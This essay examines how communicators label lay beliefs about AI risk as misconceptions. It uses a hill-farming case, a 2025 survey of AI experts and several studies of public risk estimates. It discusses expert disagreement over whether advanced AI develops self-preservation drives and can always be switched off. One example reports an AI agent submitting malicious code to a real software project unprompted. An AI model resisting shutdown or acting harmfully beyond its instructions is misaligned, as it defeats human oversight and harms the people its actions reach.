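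In 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the Cumbrian hills. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep, and officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but some farms remained restricted until 2012. Scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as lowland clay does, but plants in the acid peat of the hills kept absorbing it. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might reduce contamination. Farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hillsides would lose condition in the plots, and Wynne reports that the scientists later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

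The farmers' knowledge of grazing clearly belonged in the expert model. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later argued that a lifetime of working with hill sheep had made the farmers experts, though without formal qualifications. On that reading, the case supports recruiting people with relevant experience, but not giving every member of the public a say on every arrow in the model.

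The other reply to Wynne is that some lay beliefs are false. Lindsay Prior, a sociologist of medicine, argued in 2003 that people know a great deal about their own lives but can be plainly wrong about what causes a disease. In the radon study, the belief that the gas comes from garbage would still have been false if researchers had consulted people more respectfully.

For AI, the closest counterparts to the farmers are people who work with the systems every day. An office worker may know that colleagues approve an AI's output without reading it, which is relevant to the deployment and social response nodes. By contrast, the belief that someone can always unplug a dangerous system is about machines and buildings, so data-centre engineers can check it. Communicators can ask what evidence supports a lay suggestion, as they should with an expert's.

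Lay people have a stronger claim to choose the final node, because deciding which outcomes count as harm is a value judgement. Knowing how to train an AI system does not qualify anyone to decide whether a permanent loss of human control that kills no one should count as a catastrophe.

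## Checking which lay beliefs are labelled misconceptions

Communicators can score the same lay beliefs against several source groups' views to see how much the choice of group matters. If every group rejects a belief, they can call it a misconception without first deciding who the experts are. If only one group rejects it, they should name that group or drop the label.

The comparison only works if different kinds of expert have answered the same questions. Severin Field collected such answers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 people who work on AI.

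### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Field had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract the main objections to arguments about AI risk from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the most common objections into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

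The sample included very few safety researchers. Field puts them at 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten of the 111. However, the career percentages fit a total of 86 answers, which would mean eight. Their average ratings are all exact multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from ERA:AI, a research fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Their answers can illustrate how labels change, but they can't represent safety researchers as a whole.

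Field also asked how well respondents knew certain technical ideas. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. That share was 58% for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 63% for instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation), and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

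This result is partly about jargon. Many respondents were just as unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms, such as Markov random fields (41%). People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

The ratings formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could always turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop self-preservation drives and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. If lay beliefs cluster the same way, coders who use one camp's model may count a person's single disagreement about what AI is as several misconceptions.

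Respondents who knew less about safety research were more likely to hold the tool view. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, communicators would have a reason to prefer the safety researchers' labels, because the other groups would be judging arguments they had not heard.

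The evidence for this explanation is weak. The seven safety researchers account for part of the gap, since their average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement means that none of them agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. People may also read safety research because they are already worried. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short articles, three of which warned about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their beliefs. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments. An academic could also attribute the safety researchers' views to gaps in their knowledge, because they knew less about the harder machine-learning concepts.

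### The same beliefs scored by three groups

The labels depend on which group rates the beliefs. Suppose a belief counts as a misconception if a group's average rating is 2.5 or lower, and as accepted if it is 3.5 or higher. A belief with an average in between gets no label, because the group is unsure or its members disagree.

| Lay belief | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
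| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29, misconception | 2.93, no label | 2.71, no label |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57, misconception | 3.27, no label | 3.57, accepted |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57, no label | 3.09, no label | 3.50, accepted |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71, accepted | 3.35, no label | 3.36, no label |
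| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57, accepted | 2.40, misconception | 2.29, misconception |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14, misconception | 2.29, misconception | 1.86, misconception |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71, accepted | 3.95, accepted | 3.71, accepted |

A lay person who thinks people overstate the risk is mistaken by the safety researchers' standard and right by the industry staff's. The labels for the belief about existing methods are reversed: the safety researchers accept it and both other groups reject it. (Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

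All three groups agree on the label for only the last two statements. These depend most on values, since they concern what researchers should care about and what counts as a waste of time. The groups do not all agree on how to label the statements about how AI will behave, which make up most of an expert model.

The labels also depend on the cut-off. If any average below 3 makes a belief a misconception and any average above 3 makes it accepted, the groups agree on four of the seven statements. They all now reject the belief about off-switches and accept the one about self-preservation. But they also contradict one another on three statements, up from two, because the safety researchers now reject the belief that AIs will be tools and the other groups accept it. Under both rules, the groups conflict over whether people overstate the risk.

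The second rule also makes the off-switch belief look more clearly mistaken than it is. Academics averaged 2.93, just below neutral, and 35% of all respondents agreed with the statement, so a leaflet that called it a misconception would contradict about a third of the experts as well as the public.

Some labels depend on a single answer. If one of the seven safety researchers had rated the statement about tools one point lower, their average would have been 2.43, and the statement would have been labelled a misconception under the first rule. If one of the 14 industry staff had rated it one point lower, their average would have fallen to 3.43, and the statement would have lost its accepted label. The safety researchers' verdict on off-switches is much more secure, because their ratings would have to rise by nine points in total before the label changed.

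Field also asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and some gave opposite answers. One named the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly, and another named the belief that AI will eventually act in a way that destroys humans. A third said it was ruling out catastrophe, and a fourth said it was blaming rogue AI when the danger comes from slow damage to society, such as growing inequality. These respondents would mark very different passages if a communicator asked them to find the errors in an interview transcript.

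### When the lay belief is a number

Researchers need a different rule for scoring probabilities. They could call a lay estimate too high if it is more than three times a group's median, and too low if it is less than a third of that median.

Researchers who asked AI systems instead of choosing among people would not get independent judgements, since the models' answers probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to a survey question about this risk. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. A researcher who used these estimates as the source would be counting the expert polls again.

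| Reference | Median | Lay answer of 5% | Lay answer of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Summit attendees | 25% | Too low | Within range |
| Language models | 10% | Within range | Too high |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | 5% | Exact match | Too high |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | Within range | Too high |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Too high | Too high |

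The human groups answered different questions, so the table only illustrates the scoring.

Some lay audiences do give answers near 50%. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk and then answered questions and counterarguments from Kestin. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed surveys both before and after. The median answer was in the 40–60% band beforehand and in the 60–80% band afterwards.

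The event made the audience's estimates worse if machine-learning researchers are the standard, but better if the standard is MIRI's staff, whose mean answer to a related question in 2021 was 80%. The survey can show that people changed their minds, but not whether their new estimates were more accurate.

The audience's figures also depend on the question's wording. Kestin and Soares adapted it from the AI Impacts survey but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone might expect a 50% risk without outside intervention and a 10% risk with it, and think intervention 70% likely. That person should answer 50% to the Harvard question and 22% to the original. Comparing the 50% with the researchers' median would overstate how worried the person is.

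The answer options also hid differences. People chose from seven bands, the lowest being "under 5%", so someone who agreed with the superforecasters' 0.38% would have ticked the same box as someone who agreed with the tournament experts' 3%. Someone who agreed exactly with the machine-learning researchers would have been on the border between two bands.

The answer format can change estimates by far more than expert groups differ from one another. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In the follow-up experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

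Compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%, the graduates' first estimate for AI was about five times too high and their second was more than 100,000 times too low. A communicator who saw only the first would want to reassure people, and one who saw only the second would want to warn them. Researchers changed the examples and the answer format together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. They could find out by presenting the same examples with answers as percentages. Until then, a careful study would ask in both formats and label people's estimates too high or too low only if that holds in both.

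Format also affects how readers react to the number in a correction. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than the equivalent 1 in 20 chance, and it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. A leaflet could give the superforecasters' estimate as about 4 in 1,000 and the tournament experts' as 30 in 1,000, with the percentages alongside.

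Scoring the median answer can also misrepresent the public. Earlier work by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. If the reference is 5%, the median is three times the reference and the most common answer is a fifth of it. Researchers should score each person's answer and report how many were too high and how many too low.

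### A study that used responsible-AI experts

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) built their reference for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* from their own earlier research and a panel of eight experts. They surveyed 960 people in the US about AI that generates text and images. Each person read a short scenario, such as asking a chatbot for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. Some also read what went wrong (the chatbot suggested a cereal containing nuts), while others had to think of what could go wrong.

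The 24 scenarios illustrated 12 kinds of failure from a list that the research team had drawn up by studying reported incidents. To check the scenarios, Li and colleagues recruited specialists in responsible AI, a field that deals mainly with harms from systems already in use. Four specialists reviewed each scenario. They first chose the failures they thought best explained it, then read the team's explanation and said whether they agreed.

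At least three of the four experts agreed with the team on 21 scenarios. The team relabelled two of the rest to match the experts' first choices and settled the last one by discussion. The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had just read an argument for the team's answer. In four of the 21 scenarios, at least three experts had first chosen a failure the team had not intended.

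The specialists checked whether each scenario matched its label, but the team had already decided which failures to list. None of the 12 was an AI system pursuing a goal of its own. That omission is reasonable for a study of everyday use, where the danger is a bad recipe or an invented law and anyone can check the output. A study of catastrophe that borrowed the list would have no category for the safety specialists' main concern, and its researchers might describe people who raised it as confused.

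Li and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of failures that begin with developers, such as improper data collection. However, participants who had to imagine a failure only had to describe one, so someone who mentioned invented facts may also have known about improper data collection. It would be safer to report that few people mentioned data collection, which doesn't assume that the others were unaware of it.

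### Facts, forecasts and values

One participant wrote that AI is "non biased and fact based". This is a factual error whichever experts define the model, because anyone can catch a chatbot inventing a source. But nobody can yet check beliefs about future AI systems, and beliefs about what society should do depend partly on what people value.

Survey statements often combine more than one claim or leave their subject unclear. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a judgement about how early to start worrying. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave it an average rating of 1.86 and academics 3.18, but the ratings don't show which part they disagreed about. The statement about off-switches could refer to today's chatbots or to systems far more capable than people. Researchers should split such statements before anyone rates them,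 then report each part in wording that fits it.

| Kind of belief | Example | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | AI agents never do harmful things unless someone tells them to | "This is incorrect. In a July 2026 test, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project without being told to." |
| Contested forecast | People will always be able to turn off a misbehaving AI | "Experts disagree. In a small 2025 survey, safety researchers rejected this, but academics and industry staff were close to neutral on average." |
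| Value judgement | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | "This depends partly on what you value. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed." |

The wording for a contested forecast should name the groups surveyed, give the date, and mention if the sample was small. "Safety researchers reject this belief" is barely longer than "this is a misconception".

A communicator can still correct false beliefs about what experts think. Surveys can refute the claims that no AI researcher worries about extinction and that all of them expect it, even though surveys can't show how likely extinction is. For a contested topic, a researcher could therefore ask people what they believe about the risk and, separately, what they think each group of experts believes, and score only the second answer as right or wrong.

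Communicators should also be careful not to label value judgements as misconceptions. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a separate 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. The difference doesn't show that either group was mistaken. Two people who both put the risk at 5% can disagree about how much attention it deserves, perhaps because one cares more about future generations. A communicator can correct a false claim that someone gives as a reason, but should leave the judgement to them.

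### The harm of correcting someone who was right

A false correction can do harm whether it reassures readers or alarms them. If a leaflet wrongly tells worried readers that operators will always be able to switch off an AI, they may oppose a safeguard they need. A leaflet that wrongly tells calm readers they are underestimating the danger may cause needless fear, win support for rules that delay useful technology, or make readers less likely to believe the next warning. Field warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic and that undue alarm could lead to missed opportunities.

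People who know little about the subject may be the most vulnerable to a false correction. At the Harvard event, 60% of participants with little prior familiarity raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers' confidence also rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Still, a persuasive but mistaken leaflet could mislead newcomers and make them more confident.

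Communicators can put numbers on this trade-off. If correcting a real mistake does one unit of good and "correcting" a true belief does three units of harm, a correction is worthwhile only when the belief has more than a 75% chance of being mistaken. At 75%, the expected good (0.75 × 1) equals the expected harm (0.25 × 3).

How much evidence to require before calling a belief a misconception depends on whether the correction would reassure people or alarm them. Someone who considers a missed catastrophe much worse than needless worry will want very strong evidence before reassuring people and less before alarming them, while someone more concerned about overreaction may want the opposite. Either choice is a value judgement, which the communicator should state openly.

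A communicator can label a factual error about present-day systems a misconception under almost any threshold, because they can point to the test that refutes it. When safety researchers reject a forecast that industry staff accept, the communicator has no neutral way to show that the forecast is more than 75% likely to be mistaken. They can instead give readers each group's reasons.
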